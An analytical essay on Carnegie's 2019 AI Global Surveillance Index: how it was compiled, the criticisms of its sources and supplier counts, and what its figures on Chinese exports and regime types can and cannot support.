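# Carnegie's AI Global Surveillance Index: how it was made, how to read it and how to use it

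## What the index is and how a country gets into it

The AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index is a table of countries whose governments are documented as having AI surveillance systems. It lists the kinds of system each country has and the companies that supply them. Steven Feldstein compiled it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, which published it on 17 September 2019 with a working paper on the method and findings (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Feldstein was then an associate professor at Boise State University and a nonresident fellow at Carnegie. He had been a deputy assistant secretary for democracy, human rights and labor in the US State Department from 2014 to 2017. The index surveyed 176 countries with a small staff of one full-time researcher plus volunteers, which helps explain several of the choices described below.

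In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) asked which countries are adopting AI surveillance, which types their governments deploy, and which countries and companies supply it. He found that at least 75 of the 176 countries, or 43 percent, were using it. Safe city platforms were in use in 56 countries, facial recognition in 64 and smart policing in 52. The paper's section on smart policing gives 53, but its summary and findings both give 52, which news outlets such as WRAL TechWire repeated. The three counts overlap heavily. They add up to 172, so the 75 countries have, on average, a little over two of the three technologies.

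### The three technologies

Feldstein borrows the World Bank's description of a smart city as an urban area full of networked sensors that help officials run services such as traffic and energy. A safe city platform is the policing version, in which cameras and sensors across a city send data to a police or security command centre. The index counts only platforms with a direct link to public security. Marseille, for example, began working with the Chinese company ZTE in 2016 on a project called Big Data of Public Tranquility. The plan called for an intelligence operations centre and nearly a thousand cameras, with twice as many by 2020.

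Facial recognition software compares faces in photographs or live video with those in a database. In one of the paper's examples, Malaysian security forces partnered with the Chinese firm Yitu to give officers body cameras that check faces against a central database. Ordinary closed-circuit television does not qualify, however many cameras a city has, but this distinction turned out to be hard to keep.

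Smart policing means running large amounts of data (arrest records, locations, biometric data, social media posts) through an algorithm to guide police work. Its best-known form tries to predict where crimes will happen or who will commit them. More than 60 American police departments used a program called PredPol, which learns from two to five years of a city's crime records and takes in new incidents every day. It marks areas as small as 500 feet on a side in red on a map for patrols to visit. Feldstein points out that past records partly reflect where the police were already patrolling heavily, so the forecasts tend to send them back to the same neighbourhoods.

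A single purchase can give a country ticks in more than one column of the table. Huawei's safe city project in Belgrade, for example, as planned in 2019, would put 1,000 cameras with facial recognition and number-plate recognition at 800 locations. A country with two ticks may therefore have two separate programmes or a single contract.

### From the country list to a tick

Feldstein took his list of countries from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an academic dataset that rates political systems around the world. V-Dem leaves out states with fewer than 250,000 people. Feldstein also dropped the Palestinian territories and Zanzibar because outside sources treat them inconsistently, which left 176 countries. Hong Kong and Taiwan have their own rows, so "country" is a slightly loose term here. The table's four regime types also come from V-Dem, but Feldstein assigned countries to them using an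 average of three democracy ratings.

For each country, the researchers then searched public material in English and other languages, including news articles, company documents, academic papers, reports by non-governmental organisations and submissions from experts. Most of the material they used dated from 2017 to 2019. Feldstein sorted the sources into three tiers of reliability. The top tier held major newspapers and news magazines such as the *New York Times* and the *Economist*, the middle tier held major national media, and the lowest held web articles, blog posts and other weakly supported material. Material from the lowest tier counted only if multiple sources corroborated it.

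This rule is sensible, but it ranks publishers, and the problem with a source is often not its publisher. A first-rate newspaper can accurately report a government's announcement without anyone checking whether the cameras work. Feldstein also does not say which tier a vendor's own case study belongs to, and such case studies matter a good deal in this field. He did warn that companies such as Huawei may have an incentive to advertise their capabilities, while others play down their links to surveillance and keep documents out of public view.

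Feldstein excluded what he calls enabling technologies, meaning systems that surveillance relies on but that do not themselves carry it out. Cloud computing is a clear example, because email and satellite navigation need it as well as facial recognition cameras. Automated border gates are a less obvious one, because the paper says they capture a passenger's face, match it with a passport and check security watch-lists, which looks very much like facial recognition by a state. As a result, the paper's text discusses technologies that its table does not count. Feldstein names automated border controls among the things European democracies are racing to install, and he repeated the point to reporters, but having them did not qualify a country for the index.

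The index records only whether the sources document the presence of each technology in each country. Feldstein chose not to score intensity of use. He argued that so little information existed about how governments used their systems that scoring them would introduce significant researcher bias. That is a fair argument, particularly for a team this small, but it means that China and Denmark both have ticks for all three technologies. A tick also doesn't mean that a system is illegal or harmful, since Feldstein thought outsiders could rarely establish what a government was doing with its tools. Deployment by a single city is enough for a country to get a tick.

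Feldstein left some countries out of the index because his evidence was circumstantial or anecdotal and he could not verify enough of it. He names Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary, Peru, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Turkmenistan as examples, so there may have been others. The 101 countries without an entry include both these and countries where the search found nothing, and the table does not distinguish between the two groups. The procedure did not test whether a country was free of AI surveillance, so a missing entry does not show that it was.

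### One entry worked through: Canada

In the 2019 table, Canada has ticks for facial recognition and smart policing but not for safe cities, and its row names two companies, Avigilon and Palantir. Readers can check the sources behind a row like this because Feldstein put them in a public library on Zotero, a service for managing references, and tagged them by type of technology. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, wrote *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* after looking through that library.

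A quick check of the Canadian sources found three that seemed not to belong. One described a project in Markham, Ontario, to monitor water pipe leaks, storm flooding, energy use in city buildings, and temperature and humidity. Another was a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC about shopping malls testing facial recognition, with no government involved. The third was a Microsoft document about AI development in Canada that contained nothing about surveillance.

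Feldstein told IPVM that the Markham item was in the library to illustrate smart city technology in general. An item tagged "smart city" counted towards the index only if it was also tagged "safe city", and Markham's was not. Canada's safe city column is blank, which supports his account. He renamed the tag "smart city (non-surveillance)" to prevent the same misreading. He agreed that the mall's system, which belonged to a private developer, should not be in the database, and he removed it. The 2022 update explicitly excludes private spaces such as malls. IPVM quotes no answer from him about the Microsoft document.

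The exchange can help anyone check another row. The library mixes background reading with evidence, so a long list of items under a country proves little, and readers need to read the tags along with the documents.

Canada belongs in the index. *To Surveil and Predict* (Robertson, Khoo and Song, 2020), a study of algorithmic policing in the country, found that the Toronto police had used facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC since 2018, and that the Calgary police used an NEC product too. Vancouver's police ran a program called GeoDASH, which picks out six areas of the city where a break-in is likely within a given two-hour period. The Calgary police also used Palantir's Gotham software to combine their data sources, but not its predictive functions. The records they kept in Gotham included people's relationships and religious affiliation.

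So facial recognition was certainly in use by the time the index came out, and the tick is still justified without the mall article. The confirmation for smart policing is a little weaker, because the findings describe Vancouver's and Calgary's systems in 2020 without giving their start dates. All of this evidence comes from city police forces, although the row is labelled "Canada". Robertson and colleagues warn that a cross against a police force in their own table may mean only that they found no definitive evidence, which they attribute to a lack of public information and the difficulty of getting answers to freedom-of-information requests. The same warning would apply equally well to Feldstein's table.

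### Ordinary cameras among the sources

IPVM also made a wider complaint, which Feldstein was less able to rebut. It argued that many of the sources described plain video surveillance with no AI. The clearest examples were case studies by the Swedish camera maker Axis. Two of them, from China and South Korea, described simple network cameras and dated from 2009, although the paper says its earliest sources are from 2012. A third, from Argentina in 2013, described basic Axis cameras, with licence-plate recognition provided by another company.

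The American row had similar problems. The library's two items on the camera company Pelco were an article that mentioned a Pelco press release about a partnership with IBM and a market report that merely named the company. The only source for Infinova in the United States was a case study of conventional cameras on the Los Angeles metro.

Feldstein accepted that some material had been improperly included, said he had updated the index and promised that future public versions would include the changes. He also said he had done his best to distinguish AI systems from non-AI ones and had discounted many sources for that reason. The table in the September 2019 working paper still has the old entries, which list Axis under Argentina, Brazil, China and South Korea.

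This probably doesn't affect the headline count much. Argentina has five other companies in its row, and nobody doubts that China has AI surveillance. Removing Axis would change the company column, which IPVM also criticised on other grounds, but not the list of countries. Errors matter more for countries with few entries. Ghana, Ivory Coast and Nigeria each have one technology and one named supplier, Huawei, so one or two misread sources could decide whether such a country is in the index at all. IPVM discussed a handful of countries and suppliers and did not check the table row by row, so its examples don't give an error rate.

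IPVM also made the opposite criticism, that AI cameras were in far more than 75 countries. It wrote that the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision was selling them in virtually every country and had taken an AI roadshow to 71 cities in 20 European countries the year before. Feldstein answered that he was looking for government use at scale. He wrote that a few standalone cameras in a police department are not very informative, unlike a thousand facial recognition cameras in a capital that are linked to a security operations centre.

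Considering scale is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the published method, which is a yes-or-no test with no minimum size and explicitly gives heavy and light users the same mark. If scale did influence what was included, the researchers drew a line somewhere between a few cameras and a thousand, and readers can't find out where.

### Errors in both directions

A country can wrongly get a tick for old or ordinary cameras, or for a project that exists mainly on paper. The working paper gives an example of the second from Feldstein's interviews in Thailand. A government minister had boasted about the smart city in Phuket and talked of tracking tourists with wristbands, but Somkiat Tangkitvanich, who heads a Thai research institute, said the project turned out to consist of free Wi-Fi. Feldstein took this as a reason for more research on the ground, and he conceded that it was hard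 to tell whether governments' use of AI was "more speculative than real".

A system can also be installed but switched off. In *At least 11 police forces use face recognition in the EU*, Kayser-Bril reported on a survey by the research group AlgorithmWatch, last updated in June 2020. Spain was one of two countries in the survey that did not yet allow police to use the technology. Local police in the Spanish town of Marbella had a camera system that could recognise faces, but the feature was disabled until the law permitted it. The 2019 index gives Spain a tick for facial recognition. The tick may be based on another public body's system, but the underlying source is worth checking.

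The same survey is better evidence for the opposite error, because it shows what the researchers could have learned by asking. At least 11 of the 25 EU countries it covered had a police force that used facial recognition. Finnish and Croatian police treated their supplier's name as classified. A spokesperson for the Lithuanian police would not tell Kayser-Bril whether the force used the technology.

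A report by the Green group in the European Parliament (Greens/EFA, 2021) also lists 11 countries, in this case those whose police match photographs of suspects against databases of faces. Seven of them have no entry in the 2019 index: Austria, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia. The report gives few dates, so some of these systems may have started after September 2019. But Feldstein's definition of facial recognition does include searches of this kind, since it covers stored images as well as live ones. Hungary was one of the eight countries he left out for lack of verifiable evidence. Two years later, according to the report, its facial image registry held 30 million templates.

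Belgium was also absent from the 2019 index, and its case shows how little a search of public documents can be expected to find. In 2017 Brussels airport acquired four cameras with facial recognition software for the airport police, and according to Greens/EFA, the official body that supervises police information did not know about it. Even when governments have less to hide, the public tends to learn of new surveillance systems late. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2022) observed that people often notice them only after they are running.

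The count of 75 countries was probably too low. The mistakes that IPVM found mostly affect company names and individual sources, while the European evidence suggests that whole countries were missing. The two kinds of error do not cancel out, because they probably affect different countries. A country is easy to include and to overrate if its supplier publishes glossy case studies, but it may not appear at all if its police quietly built a database with a supplier they refuse to name.

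## Reading the figures on Chinese and American suppliers

Company publicity affects the index's supplier figures even more than it affects the list of countries. In the 2019 index, Feldstein documented Chinese technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32. Huawei supplied at least 50 countries, more than any other company. Hikvision supplied 15, Japan's NEC 14, IBM 11, Palantir 9 and the American networking company Cisco 6.

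### What a count of countries measures

Each figure is the number of countries where the researchers found a supplier, regardless of how much it had sold there. France counts once for Huawei, and the working paper's example is a showcase system that Huawei "gifted" to the town of Valenciennes in 2017. Uganda, which agreed to pay Huawei $126 million for a facial recognition system, also counts once. So the gap between Huawei's 50 countries and IBM's 11 doesn't show how much more Huawei sold.

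The counts also overlap. The Chinese and American figures add up to 95, but only 75 countries have an entry, so at least 20 of them must have technology from both. Chinese technology is present in 63 of the 75 countries, but that doesn't mean Chinese suppliers have 84 percent of the market.

The totals also include home markets. NEC's 14 countries include Japan, and Palantir's nine include the United States. Huawei's total is 50, but it appears in 49 rows of the table's "key companies" column. The missing country is presumably China, whose row begins with "Mult", for multiple suppliers. IBM appears in ten rows, one fewer than the paper's total. These differences are small, but a reader who wants the number of export customers can find it by counting the rows and leaving out the home country.

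Saudi Arabia is Feldstein's main example of a country with mixed suppliers. Huawei was helping the government build safe cities, NEC was selling it facial recognition cameras, Google was setting up cloud servers, and the British arms manufacturer BAE had sold it mass surveillance systems. The Saudi row in the table names seven companies, including Huawei, Hikvision, IBM and NEC, but not Google or BAE. Google's absence makes sense because the index excludes cloud computing. BAE's absence is harder to explain because the table lists the company under five other countries, all in the Middle East or North Africa.

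Feldstein's table only partly supports his conclusion from the index that repressive countries rarely buy from a single source. Eleven of its 30 autocracies have just one named company, which is always Chinese: Dahua in Bahrain, Hikvision in Iran and Huawei in the other nine, including Laos, Rwanda and Uganda. The column is not a complete list of suppliers, so some of these countries may have had others. In a 2022 paper, Feldstein wrote that governments with ample resources were especially likely to avoid relying on one country or supplier. This fits the table better, since a country like Saudi Arabia can afford to spread its purchases.

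### Huawei's lead and the key companies column

IPVM thought the company ranking largely reflected publicity, because Huawei and IBM had documented their city projects better than their competitors had. Its main counterexample was Hikvision, whose worldwide sales it had also cited to dispute the count of 75 countries. Customers in the United States could buy online the same facial recognition model that Hikvision supplied in Xinjiang, the region where China closely monitors its Uyghur Muslim minority. Yet the ranking credited Hikvision with only one more country than NEC.

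Feldstein's reply about government use at scale deals with part of this, since a camera for sale in an online shop is not evidence of state surveillance, but it doesn't make the ranking reliable. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, explains that one company often provides a safe city's core platform while others supply additional parts, and that nobody has systematic data on who supplies which part. Hikvision cameras connected to a Huawei platform could therefore easily go unrecorded. Feldstein later cited an estimate that Hikvision and Dahua had nearly 40 percent of the world market for surveillance cameras. That figure is for cameras in general, so it isn't directly comparable, but it makes Hikvision's near tie with NEC look doubtful.

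The key companies column has worse problems. For China, it lists Axis, Bosch, IBM, Microsoft, Seagate and Qualcomm, all of them foreign. It lists Megvii under Thailand but not under China, where the Chinese facial recognition company did 95 percent of its business. "Mult" may be meant to cover the domestic companies, but the entry would still mislead readers about who supplies the Chinese police. According to IPVM, Axis had a negligible presence in China, which openly discriminates against foreign firms in AI surveillance projects. The American row omits BriefCam, which IPVM called by far the most common AI service among US police departments.

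IPVM made at least one mistake. It wrote that the column never listed Panasonic, but the working paper lists it under Thailand. IPVM's broader criticism still holds. The column lists the companies that turned up in the sources, so "key" is too strong a word for them, and a company's absence from a row means very little.

IBM cancelled its video analytics programme in spring 2019, a few months before the index came out. The 11 countries the index lists for IBM are places where the sources documented the company's technology at some point, so it would be wrong to cite them as current customers for AI cameras.

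Feldstein told IPVM that he wanted to be accurate about who supplied what without leaving companies out altogether. IPVM sympathised, and admitted that it would struggle to name the key companies in more than 70 countries itself. The ranking of individual companies is not reliable enough to cite. The broader finding, that Chinese companies reached more countries than American ones, is much safer, because IPVM's main corrections would add sales by China's Hikvision and Dahua and reduce the importance of America's IBM.

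### From 18 countries to 47

Feldstein also used the index to argue that Chinese AI surveillance was spreading quickly, but he compared its count with one from a project that had counted different things. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, had found Chinese AI surveillance in 18 of the 65 countries in its 2018 survey of internet freedom. A year later the index recorded it in 47 of the same 65, and Feldstein wrote that the number "has risen".

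Freedom House's *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018) discusses governments that lack respect for human rights. The 18 countries it counts are those where Chinese firms such as Yitu, Hikvision and CloudWalk were combining AI and facial recognition to identify threats to "public order". It covers Huawei separately, mostly as a builder of phone and internet networks. Carnegie's index includes every kind of government and all three of its technologies, and Huawei makes up most of its Chinese total. If Freedom House left out most of Huawei's safe cities, that alone could explain much of the gap between the two counts.

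The figures also cover different periods. *Internet Freedom Declines Again, with 'Polarized Echo Chambers' Aiding Censorship Efforts* (2018), by the Internet Society, which co-sponsored the report, describes the 18 as countries that had bought monitoring technology or facial recognition systems from Chinese companies since January 2017. The index included older purchases. It lists three Chinese companies for France, one of the 65 countries. Marseille's ZTE project and Valenciennes's Huawei system both date from 2017 or earlier, so neither can be part of a rise after Freedom House's survey.

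Greitens has better evidence of growth, because her team used the same method from 2008 to 2019. They found that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese policing and public security platforms, most of them in the last several years of that period. The technology was spreading, but the comparison with Freedom House can't show how fast.

Her total is also higher than Feldstein's 63, even though she used a stricter test, under which buying Hikvision cameras was not enough. Her longer period may explain some of the difference. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives a count that looks close to Feldstein's Huawei figure. But CSIS used the AIGS Index as one of its sources, so its count is not an independent check.

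| Source | Countries | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Shahbaz | 18 of 65 | Chinese AI and facial recognition systems, in a survey covering June 2017 to May 2018 |
| CSIS | 52 | Huawei safe city agreements, including memoranda of understanding and deals with private companies |
| Feldstein | 63 of 176 | Any of the index's three technologies from a Chinese supplier |
| Greitens | at least 80 | Chinese policing and public security platforms adopted since 2008 |
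| Huawei's 2018 annual report | more than 100 | Countries and regions that its safe city products "serve", by its own account |

Greitens thought the true number probably lay between the outside estimates and Huawei's, since Huawei had a commercial reason to exaggerate. In 2022 Feldstein wrote that over 80 countries used Chinese surveillance technology, which is so close to Greitens's figure that it may not be a new count.

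### Newer evidence on suppliers

The most useful recent research measures spending. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, published a study of 11 African countries that had together spent at least $2 billion on smart city surveillance. According to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), Nigeria had spent $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. The 2019 index counts each of these countries once for Huawei, just as it counts France once for the gift to Valenciennes.

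The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese companies had supplied all 11 countries. This is less striking than it sounds, because the study's purpose was to map Chinese systems. CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* gives the study's full title as *Smart City Surveillance in Africa: Mapping Chinese AI Surveillance Across 11 Countries*.

Recent counts of African countries using Chinese surveillance technology vary with what is counted. Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, reports that sixteen African governments used Huawei's surveillance technology, and the 2019 index names Huawei in 14 African countries. If both numbers are roughly right, Huawei has gained few new African governments since 2019, though its existing customers may have bought much more. Shinn (2026), in *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects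 in Africa*, cites a higher figure, at least 26 countries with Chinese safe city systems. That total includes planned and stalled projects, so it is not a count of countries with working systems.

There is much less evidence on American suppliers. IPS reports that companies from the United States, Israel and South Korea also sell to the 11 African countries in the IDS study, but that the vast majority of the technology is Chinese. That finding covers only one region, so it can't update the index's worldwide figure of 32. Feldstein wrote in 2022 that US and European vendors had also exported AI surveillance tools to China, and that some of the systems had gone to an entity in Xinjiang.

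### Loans and Chinese intent

The summary of the 2019 paper calls China "a major driver of AI surveillance worldwide", and later the paper calls it "a major supplier", which is a weaker claim and easier to defend. Calling China a driver suggests that governments have these systems because Beijing or its companies pushed them.

The best evidence of a Chinese push to sell the technology is financial. Feldstein found that Chinese sales pitches often came with soft loans, meaning loans on easier terms than a commercial bank would offer. He thought these loans mattered most in Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan, which might not have been able to get the technology without them. In Mauritius, the terms of long-term financing from the Chinese government required the country to hire Chinese firms, and the Mauritian government then turned to Huawei for its safe city. Feldstein cites one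 of Huawei's own case studies for this.

Greitens describes a Philippine deal in more detail. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in November 2018, the two governments agreed on a system of 12,000 cameras that Huawei and another Chinese company would build. The system would cost 20.31 billion pesos, or close to $400 million, and China's Export-Import Bank would lend 19.11 billion pesos, about 94 percent of the total. Philippine legislators objected over privacy and cybersecurity, and construction had not started when the 2019 index came out.

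Such loans have continued. Guinea, which had no entry in the 2019 index, has borrowed from the same bank for surveillance systems at 324 sites in eight cities, according to Shinn. ADF Magazine, a US military publication, puts the deal at $56 million and quotes the IDS researchers as saying that Chinese loans require borrowers to buy Chinese technology.

A loan on these terms shows that Beijing supports its exporters. It is weaker evidence that Beijing wants foreign police forces to have facial recognition, because the same condition would make commercial sense in a loan for a railway. Weber argues in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* that China does have political reasons to export surveillance, such as keeping friendly autocrats in power and gaining access to data. He also cites a trade study that found China sells AI surveillance disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. His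 account of the motives is plausible, but he infers them largely from what China would gain.

Uganda is a more troubling case, because Huawei's role there seems to have gone beyond selling equipment. Feldstein relies on an August 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei employees also encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algiers and study the company's video surveillance system there, and the $126 million purchase followed. This is good evidence that Huawei promoted surveillance to a government that wanted to watch its opponents. It does not show that the Chinese state directed the sale, although Feldstein doubted that Huawei was as independent of the state as it claimed.

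His interviews in Thailand in May 2019, however, turned up no sign that Chinese companies were making a concerted effort to sell advanced AI surveillance. An interior ministry official told him that China "hasn't offered any AI" and that "Thais have to ask". Another official described a policy of balancing between foreign powers. These were a few conversations in one country, and officials may not want to admit to foreign pressure, but the paper has little other first-hand evidence of how governments buy this technology.

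In Greitens's data, countries were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms if they were strategically important to China or had high crime rates, which suggests that supply and demand both matter. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, argues that other research overstates suppliers' motives and neglects local demand. Price is part of that demand, as Chinese systems often cost 30 to 40 percent less than Western ones, according to CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa*.

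Chinese finance probably affects which company gets a contract more than whether a government wants surveillance. In the poorest countries, it may also determine whether a system gets built, since the government might not be able to afford one without a loan. The index doesn't record who paid for each system, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

### Two versions of the Belt and Road figure

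Feldstein also compared the index with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and lending, but the paper describes the result in two ways. According to the summary, 36 of the 63 countries with Chinese technology had joined the initiative. According to the findings, 36 of the 86 Belt and Road countries had "significant AI surveillance technology", with no mention of where it came from. Both can be true only if every Belt and Road country with AI surveillance had a Chinese supplier.

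The two versions lead to different conclusions, assuming that all 86 Belt and Road countries are among the 176 in the index. In the findings' version, 42 percent of them had AI surveillance, compared with 43 percent of the other countries, so membership made no difference. In the summary's version, 42 percent of them had Chinese technology, compared with 30 percent of the others. That would be a modest link, and it could reflect the kinds of countries that joined. The table has separate columns for Belt and Road membership and Chinese technology, so anyone who wants to cite the figure can first check it by counting the rows with a tick in both.

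## Comparing democracies with autocracies

Feldstein also sorted countries by political system. He found AI surveillance in 51 percent of liberal democracies, 41 percent of electoral democracies, 41 percent of electoral autocracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. He concluded from this that regime type is a poor predictor of which countries will adopt the technology. That conclusion holds up fairly well, but the ranking of the four groups is unreliable because a handful of missing countries could reverse it.

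### How the index sorts political systems

The four classes come from V-Dem, which defines them by a country's institutions. In a closed autocracy, the chief executive faces either no election or one without meaningful competition. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall well short of democratic standards. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections, and freedoms such as those of association and expression. A liberal democracy also has the rule of law, and its courts and legislature effectively oversee the executive.

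Feldstein instead classified countries by averaging three ratings with equal weight: Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2019*, the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2018* and V-Dem's index of electoral democracy. He classed countries averaging below 2.5 as closed autocracies, those from 2.5 to just under 5 as electoral autocracies, those from 5 to just under 8 as electoral democracies, and those at 8 or above as liberal democracies. These cut-offs imply a ten-point scale, but V-Dem's index runs from 0 to 1, and the source notes don't give his conversion method.

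Some of the results look odd next to V-Dem's definitions. The table lists Venezuela as a closed autocracy, although several parties contest its badly flawed elections. It lists Morocco, where an unelected king holds much of the power, and Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, as electoral democracies. Anyone who combines the index with V-Dem's own classes should expect some countries to change category.

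### How small the gap is

The working paper gives the percentages without the numbers of countries behind them, but readers can reconstruct them. The appendix lists 20 liberal democracies, 25 electoral democracies, 20 electoral autocracies and 10 closed autocracies with AI surveillance. For each count, only one whole-number total gives the published percentage after rounding. The four totals add up to 176, so the reconstruction is very probably right.

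| Regime type | With AI surveillance | All countries (reconstructed) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 20 | 39 | 51% |
| Electoral democracy | 25 | 61 | 41% |
| Electoral autocracy | 20 | 49 | 41% |
| Closed autocracy | 10 | 27 | 37% |

Knowing a country's regime type barely helps in guessing whether it is in the index. Guessing "no" for every country would be right for 101 of the 176. Knowing the regime types would change only the guess for liberal democracies, to "yes", and would raise the number of correct guesses to 102.

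The order of the classes is much less certain. If four more closed autocracies had entries, the total would be 14 of 27, or 52 percent, which would put them ahead of the liberal democracies. Seventeen closed autocracies have no entry, and the search could easily have missed four of them. In a closed autocracy the national media usually print what the government wants, and there may be no opposition politicians, campaign groups or court cases to reveal a contract. The remaining evidence often comes from Feldstein's lowest tier of sources. Turkmenistan, which any of the three ratings would place near the bottom, is among the eight countries that Feldstein excluded because the evidence was thin.

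Publicity from suppliers may have made this imbalance worse. Feldstein found it striking how many of the safe city case studies on Huawei's website were about towns in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. A company seeking new customers has good reason to publicize its European ones.

Autocracies do sometimes advertise their surveillance, however. In February 2017 Cameroon's government used the front page of its main propaganda newspaper to announce a contract with Huawei for 1,500 cameras and nine command centres (Carter and Carter, 2025, *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*). Yet Cameroon is missing from the 2019 index. The index's researchers may have judged the cameras ordinary, or they may not have seen the announcement.

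The index also missed some democracies. Austria, Belgium and Finland have no entry, although later European reports described police facial recognition in all three. If their systems were already running in 2019, the figure for liberal democracies would rise to 23 of 39, or 59 percent. So the true gap could be wider than the published one, or autocracies could have the higher rate. The index can safely be cited as evidence that liberal democracies are major users of AI surveillance, but not that democracies use it more than dictatorships.

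### Military spending

Feldstein thought military spending was a better predictor than regime type, and in his data it clearly is. Of the 50 countries that spent most on their armed forces in 2018, 40 (80 percent) are in the index, compared with 35 of the other 126 (28 percent). Guessing that the top 50 are in the index and the rest are not would be right for 131 of the 176 countries, compared with 102 when guessing by regime type.

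The military spending ranking uses total spending rather than spending as a share of the economy, so it is largely a list of big and rich countries. Size and wealth both make a country more likely to be in the index, so the overlap doesn't mean that military spending leads governments to buy AI surveillance. A big country has more cities, and one city with a qualifying system is enough for inclusion. Big countries also get more press coverage, so the researchers were more likely to find any systems they had. Rich governments can afford more technology. Fewer than a quarter of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa are in the index, which Feldstein attributed mainly to technological underdevelopment.

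Feldstein recognised part of this when he wrote that big military spenders tend to have greater economic and technological capacity. But he also suggested that a country that takes its security seriously will naturally seek the latest AI tools. His figures can't separate the two explanations, though comparing countries of similar wealth and population would help. He proposed looking at internal security budgets, which seem more relevant than military budgets because the police run most of these systems.

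Secrecy affects the military spending list too. Six of the ten closed autocracies in the table, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, have no ranking, so the "top 50" covers only countries with usable figures.

Wealth probably explains some of the regime result as well. Fifteen of the 20 liberal democracies in the index are among the top 50 military spenders. If rich countries are more likely to have AI surveillance, and liberal democracies tend to be rich, then liberal democracies could have a higher adoption rate than other regimes even if democracy itself made governments less inclined to buy the technology. Testing this requires a comparison that adjusts for wealth.

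### What the trade data add

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI, and more likely to buy it from China. This main finding seems to contradict Feldstein's.

The researchers started with the index's bibliography. They could confirm that 313 of its roughly 1,300 items described an international AI deal. Some of the rest were background reading or purchases from domestic companies, which are not trade, so they are not all mistakes. The researchers then searched for deals by every company in the Carnegie material and by 2,878 surveillance AI firms from a financial database. Software extracted the details and research assistants checked them. This produced 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, including sales to private buyers. The main analysis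 covers the 100 largest economies. The researchers divided these using Polity, another dataset on political systems, and counted countries scoring 7 or more as mature democracies.

Before any adjustment, the deals show a difference in the same direction as the index, with mature democracies averaging 18.2 import deals each and other countries 8.5. Beraja and colleagues based their headline finding on a different comparison, which adjusted for the size of both economies and the distance between them. For each pair of countries, they checked whether one had sold surveillance AI to the other, and whether it had sold other advanced products, in categories chosen to cover fields such as robotics and genomics.

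Autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import one of the other technologies from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, or about half a point. So these governments import more surveillance AI than you would expect from their other high-tech imports. They don't import more of it than mature democracies do, though the study's abstract can easily be misread that way.

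The result for China is larger. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its other advanced exports, with a standard error of about 10 points. The equivalent American figure was close to zero. Adjusting for Chinese aid hardly changed the estimate, so aid doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

Beraja and colleagues say their results also hold when they use only deals from the Carnegie sources. That somewhat overstates the support for this result, because the estimate falls to 16.6 points with a standard error of 9.9, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The Chinese figures in the table reporting this estimate are also identical, to the third decimal place, to those in another table that covers only deals up to 2017, so one of the two may be a copying error.

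The finding about unrest is tentative. The researchers counted reports of unrest in a worldwide news database, using a broad definition that runs from expressions of disapproval to mass violence. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance that it imported Chinese surveillance AI in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The standard errors are between 4 and 5 points, so the result is borderline. The researchers found no such increase in mature democracies. They also found no clear increase in imports from the United States, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

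### Why both results can be right

The index records whether a country has an AI surveillance system, whoever made it. Japan's NEC and Israel's AnyVision appear in the rows of their own countries, but a sale by either company to its own government would not be in the trade data. Several rich democracies have domestic suppliers, which raises their presence in the index without adding to their imports. Unlike the index, the trade study also adjusts for wealth. A rich democracy and a poorer autocracy can both have AI surveillance even if the autocracy spends a larger share of its technology budget on it.

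The same reasoning applies to Feldstein's claim that China sells to liberal democracies as much as to authoritarian markets. His table names Chinese companies in 14 of the 39 liberal democracies and 27 of the 75 autocracies other than China, or 36 percent of each group. Beraja and colleagues describe China's deals as split nearly equally between mature democracies and all other countries. Unver and Ertan found in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that China and the United States both export AI to democratic and authoritarian countries.

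The claim is therefore sound as a description of where Chinese technology has gone, but the trade still differs with the buyer's political system. Among countries that have AI surveillance, Chinese companies appear in 27 of 29 autocracies, again excluding China, but in only 14 of 20 liberal democracies.

CSIS (2019) found that Huawei's partners in 73 safe city agreements tended to be "non-liberal". This may not contradict Feldstein's findings, because 137 of the 176 countries in his index are not liberal democracies by his scoring. A company that sold evenly across the world would therefore have mostly non-liberal customers.

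### Having a system and abusing it

These figures don't show how governments use their systems. The United States and China both have ticks for smart policing, but the ticks cover very different practices. In Xinjiang, a police platform combines data from cameras, checkpoints, wireless networks, and health and banking records, and security forces detain the people it flags for questioning. In the United States, PredPol maps direct patrols to particular blocks, which raises real concerns about bias.

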